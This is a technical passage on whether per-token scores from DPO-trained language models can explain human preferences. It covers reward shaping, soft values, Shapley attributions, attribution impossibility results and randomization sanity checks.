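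For a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on complete responses was 92.6% with the usual loss and 92.5% with the extra terms. Accuracy from only the first half of each response rose from 51.1%, about as good as guessing, to 84.7%. The average squared jump from one token to the next fell from 9.18 to 0.06. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 where an 8 should be, the usual model's output fluctuated throughout, while the new model's output dropped sharply at the error. The two models agree with the annotators almost equally often but would produce very different heat maps, so accuracy on preference pairs is no evidence for one division over another. Nikulkov changed the loss on purpose, and these are not DPO models, so we can't infer from this experiment how much two ordinary DPO runs would differ.

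### In what sense the division is unique

The simplest good reply to this argument is that the scores are reproducible, because a given trained model and reference model assign every token exactly one score. Zhao and colleagues defend their use of the scores partly on this ground, though they also find that the highest-scoring tokens change during training. Reproducibility makes the scores a reliable description of the trained and reference models, but it doesn't show that the preferences required those scores, since the scores from policies 1 and 2 are both perfectly reproducible.

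A stronger reply is that a reward for *every possible* response does fix the division. Only one log-ratio matches such a reward, by a uniqueness result that Rafailov and colleagues proved in the original DPO paper. That log-ratio fixes the probability of every response, and these probabilities fix the token scores. For instance, the probability of starting with A is the sum of the probabilities of AC and AE.

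Shaping makes no difference here. Whether we start from the first or the second row of the Australian table, the optimal policy is the same and so are the token scores in the third. The advantage is a well-defined quantity even when the token reward behind it is not. A log-ratio must also satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\, \exp(\text{score of } a/\beta) = 1$$

at every state, because the trained model's probabilities have to add up to one. Within each class of equivalent rewards, only one reward meets this condition everywhere.

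This reply is correct, and the two-policy example is consistent with it, because the policies assign different probabilities to responses outside the training pair. Policy 1 gives AE a probability of 0.30 and policy 2 gives it 0.20. If annotators compared AC with AE, policy 1 would predict an even split and policy 2 that 60% choose AC. With enough votes on that pair, at least one of the policies would no longer fit the data.

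Real datasets contain too few comparisons to determine how the reward is divided among tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prompt has about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses, while the dataset Nikulkov used has about 80,000 pairs. The network has to generalize from the pairs it was trained on to assign rewards to nearly all responses, and the token scores depend on those rewards.

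Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, offer a different defence of the log-ratio. They ask which form of reward makes preference training arrive at a given target policy. Suppose the preferred responses come from the reference model and the rejected ones from some other policy. Suppose also that the step from that other policy to the reference model resembles the step from the reference model to the target. More precisely, for every response $y$,

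$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y)} \propto \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Under this condition, Won and colleagues prove that $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus any constant, is the only form of reward for which training recovers the target.

They checked this on artificial data, where DPO came closer to the target than the other training methods tested. The theorem assumes that every response has nonzero probability and that the training pairs cover all responses. It also treats each response as a single item, and the items in the artificial data contain no tokens. The result supports using the log-ratio to score whole responses, but it supports a particular division among tokens only by first fixing the whole distribution, as in the previous reply.

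### What other data could settle

Even complete coverage would determine the token scores but not the token reward behind people's choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how precisely unlimited data of different kinds would determine a reward. Its setting is more general than text generation and discounts later rewards, but it includes the Bradley-Terry model of noisy choices. Comparisons of complete sequences determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping, and they leave rewards for steps that can never occur undetermined. Knowing the kind of optimal policy that DPO's theory describes doesn't help, because it leaves the same ambiguity.

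If people could compare arbitrary fragments of a sequence, including a single step against no step at all, an unlimited number of their choices would determine the reward for every possible step. For text, annotators would have to judge whether adding a particular word at a particular point is better than adding nothing, and by how much on average. People probably do not have stable opinions about this for most words, and ordinary preference datasets contain no such comparisons.

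Skalse and colleagues add that ambiguity is harmless if every reward compatible with the data gives the same result in the intended use. Shaping is harmless for training a language model because all the shaped rewards have the same optimal policy. This is why DPO can work well without determining how the reward is divided among tokens. But colouring tokens by their reward to explain a preference depends on that division, and equivalent rewards can give completely different colours.

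Since many rewards are equivalent, Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for the one that is easiest to read. They keep the learned reward $r$ fixed and adjust the potential $\Phi$ to minimize a measure of complexity. One measure is the average size of the rewards, which favours having only a few far from zero. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards.

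Jenner and Gleave tested their method on a 10-by-10 grid where an agent earns a reward for reaching one corner. Shaping with random potentials made the reward look like noise, and the method recovered something close to the original. The method worked less well on rewards learned from comparisons in the same grid, which stayed noisy whatever potential they chose. They take the remaining noise as a sign of errors in what the model learned, since shaping couldn't account for it.

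The same procedure could concentrate the token scores of a DPO-trained model on a few words without changing how it ranks any two responses to the same prompt. Readers might well find the new scores more convincing, but the annotators' choices would support them no better than the old ones. Jenner and Gleave propose showing users several equivalent versions of a reward, one for each measure of simplicity. If a response's tokens are coloured by score, comparing versions would at least let readers see which highlights depend on the choice of potential.

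## What a token's score counts and what it leaves out

A word's score does not measure how the response's implicit reward would change without that word, because it leaves out the word's effect on the scores of later words. Readers will naturally, but wrongly, take strong colouring as a sign that the response would have earned a different implicit reward without the word.

### Each token has two roles

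A language model predicts each token of a response, then uses it as context for predicting every later token. In "this drug is not safe for children", the model predicts "not" and then uses it as context for "safe" and every word that follows. The score of "not" compares the two models' predictions of that word, while any effect it has as context appears in the scores of later tokens.

We can separate the two roles exactly. Write $s_t$ for the score of the token at position $t$ and $R(y)$ for the implicit reward of the response $y$. Replace that token with another and leave the rest of the text alone, so that $y$ becomes $y'$ and the scores become $s'$. Earlier tokens keep their scores, because the models predict each token only from what precedes it. The implicit reward therefore changes by

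$$R(y') - R(y) = \underbrace{(s'_t - s_t)}_{\text{as the item predicted}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k>t} (s'_k - s_k)}_{\text{as context}}.$$

The sum on the right is empty for the last token, but it can have hundreds of terms for the first token of a long response. Even for the last token, the effect of replacing it is the difference between its score and the substitute's, so we also need to know the substitute's score.

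Deleting a token works the same way, except that nothing replaces it. In the Lucifer example, deleting the opening compliment lowers the longer response's score by 0.10. Only 0.02 of that is the compliment's own score. The other 0.08 is lost because the hedging remark scores lower without the compliment. A heat map shows the 0.08 on the hedging remark, although it depends on the compliment.

### The score as a change in prospects

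There is a more positive way to describe what the score measures. At the optimum a token's score is its advantage, meaning its reward plus the change in value it causes. If only the finished response earns a reward, the value of an unfinished text is its soft value, $U$, an exponential average over the reference model's continuations. For a finished response, $U$ is just the final reward. Every token but the last has a reward of zero, so its advantage is the change in $U$. The last token's advantage is the final reward minus the soft value just before it, which is also the change in $U$. For every token, then,

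$$\text{score} = U(\text{text including the token}) - U(\text{text before it}).$$

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove a version of this that doesn't require an optimal model. They wanted a process reward model, which grades a solution step by step, without paying anyone to label the steps. Their proposition takes two language models and treats $R(y)$, the log-ratio of the whole response times $\beta$, as the final reward. The scores up to position $t$ then add up to the soft value of the text so far:

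$$\sum_{i \le t} s_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[ e^{R(y)/\beta} \;\Big|\; y_{\le t} \Big].$$

The proof is short. By definition, $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ is the trained model's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. This ratio is the product of a ratio for the text so far and a ratio for the continuation. The ratio for the text so far is the same whatever comes next, so it can move outside the average. Averaging the ratio for the continuation under the reference model gives

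$$\sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c) = 1,$$

provided the reference model gives some probability to every continuation the trained model can write. Only the ratio for the text so far remains, and $\beta$ times its log is the sum of the scores so far.

A token's score therefore measures how that token changes the response's prospects, assuming the rest of the response is redrawn from the reference model. The words that actually follow don't affect the score. If two responses share their first twenty tokens, those tokens have the same scores in both, even if one response ends well and the other turns into nonsense.

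Nothing in the proof depends on how anyone trained the model. Yuan and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the result covers DPO, its variants and even training on single responses labelled right or wrong. But it also covers a model trained on random labels, with "prospects" measured by whatever implicit reward that model happens to have. The proposition tells us what the scores mean without giving any evidence that the model has learned what people prefer. (Whether low scores fall on faulty steps is a matter for experiment.)

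Yuan and colleagues show that, for a fixed final reward, soft value lies between the mean reward over continuations and the reward of the best continuation. It approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. When $\beta$ is small, a text can have a high soft value because of one high-reward continuation that the reference model would rarely write.

### Four responses and one reward

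A small example shows how much a token's score can differ from the effect of replacing that token. Let $\beta = 1$. Each response consists of A or B followed by C or D, and the reference model gives all four responses the same probability. AC has a reward of 1, and the other three have a reward of 0. For instance, A might be a sound argument and C the correct conclusion, where annotators want both.

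The soft value is $\ln\frac{e+3}{4} = 0.357$ before the first token, $\ln\frac{e+1}{2} = 0.620$ after A, and zero after B. Subtracting gives the optimal model's scores.

| Response | First token | Second token | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | +0.263 | +0.380 | +0.643 |
| AD | +0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| BC | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| BD | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

Replacing C with D in AC lowers the reward from 1 to 0, and the whole drop appears at the second position, where the score falls from +0.380 to −0.620. Replacing A with B also lowers the reward from 1 to 0, but the first position accounts for only 0.620 of the drop. The other 0.380 comes from C, whose score falls to zero because C adds no reward after B.

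Both tokens of AC are indispensable, but neither has a score anywhere near 1. Removing either one loses the whole reward of 1, so the two losses add up to 2. No division of that reward between the tokens can give each a score equal to its loss, so this problem isn't specific to token scores.

In the example, A and B are equally likely under the reference model and their scores average −0.047, so zero is not the score of a typical token. Rafailov and colleagues show that, at any position, the average score of tokens sampled from the reference model is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence of the reference model from the trained one. This average is below zero wherever the two models differ.

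*Shapley values*, from game theory, divide the credit differently. They treat tokens as players in a team and, like the Shapley-Shubik method described earlier, average what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. For text, a baseline response supplies the tokens that haven't joined yet. With BD as the baseline, A alone makes AD and C alone makes BC, and neither adds anything. Whichever joins second adds 1, so each gets 0.5. The split depends heavily on the baseline. With AD as the baseline, A is there from the start, and C gets all the credit.

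Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies. The shares must add up to the total and combine linearly when games are combined. A player who never makes any difference must get nothing, and two players who make the same difference in every situation must get equal shares. A and C are interchangeable in this sense because neither earns any reward without the other. Yet C's score is 45% higher than A's, solely because C comes second. If the model wrote the second position first, C would score 0.263 and A 0.380, and averaging over the two orders would give each token 0.321.

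Frye and colleagues drop the condition of equal shares and let the user give some orders more weight than others. If all the weight goes on one order, each player gets what it adds to the players before it. Applied to soft values from left to right, this rule produces exactly the token scores, so they belong to a well-founded family of attributions. Frye and colleagues recommend unequal weights where some features cause others, such as putting a person's age before their education in census data. A similar argument could be made for text, since a model's earlier tokens influence its later ones. But the annotators in the example see a finished response and reward the combination of A and C, not the order in which the model wrote them.

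Crediting features in order tends to favour early ones. Frye and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. When they credited the steps in time order, the credit fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. Ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. The later steps were as informative as the early ones, but they added little to what the early steps had already provided.

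### Errors that earlier text makes likely

Mistakes in a response can lose their scores in the same way. Suppose a response computes 17 × 6 and then states the result as its final answer. The reference model gets the product right half the time, and it always states the right answer after a right product. After a wrong product, it repeats the wrong number 99% of the time and corrects itself 1% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the scores in a response that gets both numbers wrong, under the optimal model for each value of $\beta$.

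| | $\beta$ very large | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta$ near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong product | −0.495 | −0.608 | −0.392 | 0 |
| Wrong final answer | −0.010 | −0.017 | −0.540 | −1 |

With $\beta = 1$, the final answer scores almost zero, even though correcting it would raise the reward by 1. The response was already very likely to end in the wrong answer, so writing it hardly changed the likely outcome. A teacher might well agree that the solution went wrong at the product. But an annotator who checked only the last line rejected the response because of a number that the heat map shows as almost white.

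With $\beta = 0.1$ the final answer has the more negative score. The soft value now gives much more weight to the rare continuation in which the model corrects itself, so a wrong product leaves the prospects fairly good until the last number spoils them. The task, the reward and the reference model are the same in every column, yet the choice of $\beta$ decides which error looks worse. (Each column has its own optimal model, so this is more than a change of scale.)

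The best-known coloured example contains two errors in a row. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The colours marked both errors. This is compatible with the soft-value reading, since a salary of 250k makes a management position more likely but not certain. A better test would use a second error that the first makes almost certain, and would repeat this for several values of $\beta$.

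### Whether the impossibility theorems apply

Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who sees only a complete and linear attribution and has to choose between two accounts of the model's behaviour near a given input, such as that raising a certain feature raises the output or that raising it lowers the output. They prove that the probability of accepting the first account when it is true and the probability of accepting the second when that is true, each in the worst case over models, add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin flip achieves.

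The proof uses the fact that a complete method must divide up the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. One can therefore keep the model unchanged near the input and change it elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value. Models with opposite behaviour near the input can then have identical attributions.

The theorem assumes that features vary continuously and that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to join any behaviour inside the neighbourhood to straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks are. The method must be complete for every model and every baseline. It must also be linear, meaning here that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its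 own function.

Token scores don't meet all of these conditions, so the theorem, as stated, does not cover them. Tokens are discrete, but this is a minor obstacle because Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for features with more than a few distinct values. Completeness is a larger obstacle. With the reference model's responses as the baseline, the attributions for AC would have to add up to 0.750, which is the difference between its implicit reward and the average implicit reward. The token scores add up to 0.643 because their baseline is a different model instead of an average over other responses. Linearity also fails whenever an early token makes some later tokens more likely under the reference model, because the early token's score then includes part of the reward that those later tokens bring.

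The idea behind the proof still works, and we can build a direct example by comparing two trained models, again with $\beta = 1$ and the uniform reference model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Probability of C after A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Probability of C after B | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Scores of A and C in AC | +0.095, +0.095 | +0.095, +0.095 |
| Change in implicit reward when B replaces A | +0.292 | −1.905 |

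The two models differ only in what they predict after B, so a heat map of AC, which contains no B, looks the same for both. But replacing A with B raises the implicit reward under model 1 and lowers it sharply under model 2. We therefore cannot tell from a response's heat map even whether changing an early token would raise or lower the reward.

This result shows what *could* happen, and the problem might be less severe in trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues addressed the same objection with experiments on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, using ten networks for each. Integrated gradients and a common version of Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient of the output, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. These results don't carry over to token scores either, but they show that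 the problem isn't confined to specially constructed models.

Making the change and running the model again is safer. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a smooth model responds to a small change in ten pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Testing one substitute for one token takes far fewer runs, with just one more pass through each of the two language models.

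### Methods that treat tokens as inputs

Other methods measure a token's effect as context by changing or removing part of the text and seeing how the output changes. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for the pieces of a response, using an explicit reward model to score combinations of pieces. An explicit reward model doesn't predict the response, so every token counts only as an input. There are $2^N$ combinations of $N$ pieces, so *SCAR* groups the tokens of longer responses into phrases or sentences and approximates the values.

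Cao and colleagues replace missing pieces with blanks, so the reward model scores text unlike the complete responses it was trained on. Frye and colleagues warn about a similar problem in census data, where mixing features from different people can produce a record of a husband who has never married. Cao and colleagues say they would ideally resample the missing pieces from the language model. That would bring their values closer to token scores, though the values would still be averages over the orders in which pieces are added.

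*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses derivatives instead of blanks. It estimates how a reward model's output would change if probability shifted among the candidate tokens at one position, and combines this estimate with the shift that makes the sampled token more likely. Because the estimate is first-order, it describes small shifts better than it describes replacing a token outright.

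*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to an ordinary language model but keeps the two roles separate. The method holds a response fixed and measures its log-probability twice, once with the original prompt and once with selected prompt tokens masked. It divides the difference among the masked tokens by tracing it backwards through the network. A token's share is positive if it supported the response and negative if it worked against it. In one example, the prompt mentions a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton. The two names supply candidate answers, and the phrase "the author of the play" determines which of them the question is about.

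Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace's rankings by masking the highest-ranked prompt tokens first and tracking how quickly the response's log-probability fell. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 sets of tasks. Because the response is fixed, DeltaTrace gives the response's tokens no credit. It credits prompt tokens for their effect as context, whereas a token score credits a response token for being more or less probable than before.

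The same measurement could supply what the token score leaves out. After replacing an early response token, we can measure how the log-probability of all the later tokens changes under the trained model, then subtract the change under the reference model. Multiplying the result by $\beta$ gives exactly the context term in the replacement formula. Reporting this term beside the token's score would show readers when a later token's high score depended on a low-scoring token.

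### The defence that the question is a good one

Someone who uses token scores can reply that the scores are right and that readers have misunderstood what they measure. We often judge a decision by how it changed the chances of success at the time. A chess commentator calls a move a blunder if it turns a winning position into a losing one, even if the opponent later also blunders. Reinforcement learning uses advantages to credit decisions for the same reason.

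Liang and colleagues prove a result that strengthens this reply. Compare the outcome of an action with the outcome of an alternative drawn at random from the same policy, letting that policy make all later decisions in both cases. On average, the difference is the action's advantage. An advantage is therefore a real comparison with what might have happened instead. The token score has the same structure, except that the reference model supplies both the alternatives and the continuations, and a soft average replaces the plain one. If $Q(a)$ is the soft value after token $a$, and $a'$ is an alternative drawn from the reference model, then

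$$\text{score of } a = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \text{ref}}\Big[ e^{(Q(a') - Q(a))/\beta} \Big].$$

The reply works well when the task is to choose the next word or find where a solution went wrong. In the arithmetic example with $\beta = 1$, it is reasonable to point someone to the wrong product instead of the final answer. The reply is less convincing as a defence of heat maps that claim to explain a preference. An annotator compares two finished texts, so the natural question is whether the winner would still have won without a certain phrase. In the four-response example, A improved the prospects by 0.263, but replacing A would have lost the entire reward.

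The reply also matters only if the prospects of earning the model's own implicit reward are worth knowing, and that reward may not track what annotators wanted. An accurate caption for a response coloured by token score would be "how much each word raised the expected implicit reward, had the reference model written the rest", with "expected" in the soft sense. Separate evidence would be needed to caption it "why people preferred this response".

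## Tests that scramble the model or the preference labels

In a randomization test, researchers destroy what a model learned from people's choices and see whether its heat maps change. A map that looks the same afterwards can't have been showing people's preferences. The test was devised for image classifiers and needs some adjustment for token scores, because they compare two language models instead of describing one.

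### The original tests on images

A saliency map is the image version of a coloured response. It highlights the pixels that an attribution method rates as most important to a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that several popular kinds of map look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture. An edge detector doesn't use a trained model, so its output can't explain one, even though the outline of a bird looks like a convincing explanation of the answer "bird".

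Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The first scrambles the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones in 17 stages, working from the output layers down to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In a variant, they randomized only one layer. For the second test, they shuffled the labels of a set of training images, trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The memorizing network could only guess on new images, so a map that looks the same for both networks can't reflect a real connection between images and labels.

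They measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation compares the pixels' order of importance in the two maps, with or without their signs. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch and is high when their light and dark areas coincide. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The plain gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This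 method multiplies a gradient by the input image, so the image can be seen in the map whatever the gradient is. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead, its structure still dominated the result.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) measured how much this multiplication matters. On images, leaving it out nearly halved the similarity between original and scrambled maps. On a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, the maps changed under scrambling with or without the multiplication. The method sums many internal dimensions into one number per word, so the multiplier's effects probably cancel out.

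Each token score also includes the reference model's log-probability for that token, which stays the same when someone scrambles the trained model. This term doesn't cancel out, because it appears only once in each score.

### Objections and repairs

Critics of these tests accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they dispute what passing or failing shows. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that some methods failed because of the task used in the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network's map should highlight it, and a random network's map may well do the same. The similarity between the two maps is therefore not evidence against the method.

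Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which they knew what the right map was. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient also passed. They conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

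The same problem could arise with text. In the edited summary by Rafailov and colleagues, a salary of 250k replaced one of 38k. If the reference model also found 250k surprising, the number would stand out even in a map that had nothing to do with preferences. Following Yona and Greenfeld, one could build preference pairs in which a very predictable phrase decides the label and rare but irrelevant names appear on both sides, so that a faithful map would have to highlight the predictable phrase.

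Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The first concerns how to measure similarity. They prove that, for patches with given average values and no negative correlation, expected SSIM is lowest when the two maps are unrelated. A method that outputs random noise therefore does extremely well on these checks, although it explains nothing, and methods with noisy maps have an unfair advantage.

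The second problem is that scrambling from the top down leaves much of the model unchanged. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, random layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after scrambling. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomized individual layers in one such network and found that the outputs for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. If scrambling barely changes a model, the map that best explains it should barely change either. Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each method highlighted and measured the effect on the classifier. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomization test, did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

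*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) offers two repairs. The first averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise. Gradient-based methods then did worse, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, using the entropy of a histogram of its values, instead of comparing maps. None of the ten methods tested produced maps as disordered as a random map, and no method was consistently the best.

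### Scrambling one of two models

Testing token scores this way requires a definition of the untrained model. If it is the reference model, every score is zero and the heat map is blank. This is a real advantage over an edge detector, whose output doesn't depend on the model, but it follows from the definition of the score. Any other change to the model, including training on meaningless labels, would produce nonzero scores.

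The closer parallel to Adebayo and colleagues' first test is to replace all the trained model's weights with random ones and leave the reference model alone. Suppose the scrambled model gives every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 about the same probability. The log of that probability is −11.76, so the score of a token with reference probability $p$ is

$$\beta\,(-11.76 - \log p).$$

The quantity $-\log p$ is the token's *reference surprisal*, which is high for words that the reference model did not expect.

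| Reference probability | Reference surprisal | Score after scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | −11.65β |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | −9.46β |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | −4.85β |

All three scores are negative, but they differ widely. Once the colour scale adjusts to their range, the predictable words are at one end and the rare ones at the other. The map has a clear structure and would probably highlight names, numbers and unusual word choices, even though the model behind it has learned nothing. The scores also still add up exactly to the response's implicit reward.

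Scrambling the reference model instead gives the opposite result. A token's score is then β times the sum of 11.76 and the log of its probability under the trained model, so the most predictable words score highest. Scrambling both models to near-uniform output makes every score about zero. The test's outcome therefore depends heavily on which model one scrambles.

The repair based on disorder doesn't help here, because it would compare the spread of reference surprisals with the spread of the original scores. If the surprisals were more varied, the token score would rate well for a reason unrelated to preferences.

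The calculation can be used more simply, without scrambling anything. Multiplying by β and adding a constant don't affect a correlation, so the correlation between the original map and the scrambled one is exactly the correlation between the token scores and reference surprisal. A useful control is therefore to compute the reference surprisal of every token and measure how well it predicts the trained model's scores. If it predicts them closely, readers could get much the same heat map from the reference model alone, without any preference data.

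In practice a random network isn't perfectly uniform, which makes the literal test slightly misleading. Suppose reference surprisal has a standard deviation of 2 across the tokens of a response, and the random network adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its log-probabilities. The correlation between the scrambled map and reference surprisal then falls from 1 to $2/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.89. This noise alone would make the original map look less like the scrambled one, which is Binder and colleagues' first objection.

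The best benchmark for the control is the placebo suggested earlier, a second DPO model trained on randomly assigned labels. Zero isn't quite right because reference surprisal is part of the token score, which is β times the reference surprisal minus β times the trained model's surprisal. If the two surprisals have equal spread and a correlation of $r$, the score correlates with reference surprisal at $\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$. With $r = 0.98$ this is 0.1, even if the differences between the models are pure noise. Training can also make a model more confident in general, raising the probability of likely words and lowering that of unlikely ones. Scores would then correlate negatively with surprisal without reflecting a judgement about any particular word.

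### Shuffled and reversed labels

The second of Adebayo and colleagues' tests also requires that model. An experiment on DPO could train three models from the same reference model, on the same pairs in the same order. The first would use the recorded labels. The second, the placebo, would use labels shuffled by a coin toss for each pair. The third would use reversed labels, so that every rejected response becomes the preferred one. All three would then score the same new responses.

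Reversing the labels adds something that the image tests lack. At the start of training every pair pushes its two responses apart with equal force, so swapping the labels simply turns every push around. After one small step, a token's score in the reversed run is therefore almost exactly the negative of its score in the ordinary run. Later the runs drift apart, and some scores may end up moving the same way in both. Writing $s^+$ for a token's score with the recorded labels and $s^-$ for its score with the reversed ones, we can split the ordinary score into two parts:

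$$s^+ = \underbrace{\frac{s^+ - s^-}{2}}_{\text{flips with the labels}} + \underbrace{\frac{s^+ + s^-}{2}}_{\text{stays}}.$$

The numbers in the next table are invented, using words from the pair about the blue sky.

| | Recorded | Reversed | Shuffled, average | Part that flips | Part that stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rayleigh" | +0.30 | −0.26 | +0.01 | +0.28 | +0.02 |
| "stuff" | −0.20 | +0.04 | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
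| Line break | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.01 | +0.11 |

The other runs show that the line break would have scored about the same whichever responses people had preferred, even though an ordinary heat map would mark it as a moderately good token. The labels account for almost all of the score of "Rayleigh", but less than two-thirds of the score of "stuff".

Part of a token's score can stay the same when the labels are reversed without indicating a problem. Suppose two candidate tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. Training on the recorded labels raises the log-odds of the first by 1, and training on the reversed labels lowers them by 1. The first token's probability becomes 0.73 in the first run and 0.27 in the second, so its scores are +0.38 and −0.62. These average −0.12 only because equal and opposite changes in log-odds produce unequal changes in log-probability. The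 second token has the same average. An offset shared by every candidate at a position isn't evidence that training favoured one of them.

If part of a token's score changes sign when the preference labels are reversed, that part depends on the labels, but it doesn't necessarily reflect what the annotators cared about. For example, if preferred responses are usually longer, reversing the labels also reverses any reward for length. The same is true of rewards for formatting and the end-of-response token.

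One shuffled run isn't enough. Suppose a word appears in one response of each of 100 pairs, and that response won 60 times. The word gets 60 pushes up and 40 down, a net 20 up. If a coin toss decided each winner, the net push would typically be about 10, up or down, so a single shuffled run could easily produce a score half as large as the real one. Averaging several shuffles removes most of this noise, but perhaps not all of it, since Wu found that explicit reward models trained with half their labels swapped favoured length more strongly than before.

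The experiment also needs a stopping point. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network had memorized the random labels, whereas DPO often runs through the data only once. Training the shuffled model for as many steps as the original keeps the comparison closer to ordinary practice. If the shuffled model then stays closer to the reference model, its scores will be smaller overall, and comparing rankings would be fairer than comparing sizes. The experiment should also include a second run with the recorded labels and a different random seed. If the maps from the two recorded-label runs correlate at only 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between the recorded and shuffled maps means that the labels made little difference.

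### Forward and reversed training in TIS-DPO

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, come closest to this design in practice, although they wanted to improve training and not to test explanations. Their method gives each token its own weight in the DPO loss. To find the weights, they train one model with ordinary DPO and another on the same pairs with preferred and rejected responses swapped. The weight of a token depends on the log of its probability under the first model, $\pi^+$, over its probability under the second, $\pi^-$. Both models have the same reference model, so it cancels:

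$$\log\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-} = \log\frac{\pi^+}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \log\frac{\pi^-}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{s^+ - s^-}{\beta}.$$

Apart from a factor of $2/\beta$, this is the part of the token score that changes sign when the preference labels are swapped. TIS-DPO discards the part that stays the same, which an ordinary heat map includes. A heat map could leave that part out too, but this would require one more training run.

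Reversing the labels has a strong effect. On a dataset that includes reasoning and maths, a model trained on reversed pairs won only 3.1% of comparisons against one trained normally, and its average rating on a ten-point scale was 2.5 instead of 6.6. The drop is so large that the reversed model may have become generally incoherent instead of learning the opposite preferences. If so, some of the difference between the two models would reflect damage to the text.

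The weights are useful in training. On a safety dataset, TIS-DPO produced safe responses 96.7% of the time, compared with 74.9% when every token had the same weight and 21% when the weights were random. Liu and colleagues also limit how extreme the log-ratio can be. When they widened the allowed range from [−0.5, 1.5] to [−4, 8], safe responses fell to 91.8%. The most extreme ratios, which would have the strongest colours on a heat map, may therefore be among the less reliable ones, though the drop could also have come from very large weights disrupting training.

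Subtracting the reversed model still leaves weights that tend to rise from beginning to end in long responses, whether preferred or rejected. Since a high weight means a high log-ratio in a preferred response and a low one in a rejected response, the two models' predictions diverge further as a response goes on. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias and suggest that it arises because the models have more context at later positions. When they shrank the weights by 0.5% per token to compensate, the share of safe responses rose slightly, to 97.9%.

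They also swapped the labels of a random 20% of the pairs. The share of safe responses fell from 74.4% to 65.2% with ordinary DPO, but only from 96.7% to 93.2% with TIS-DPO. They compared the finished models but not the token scores before and after the swap, so the experiment doesn't show whether a heat map of those scores would have changed.

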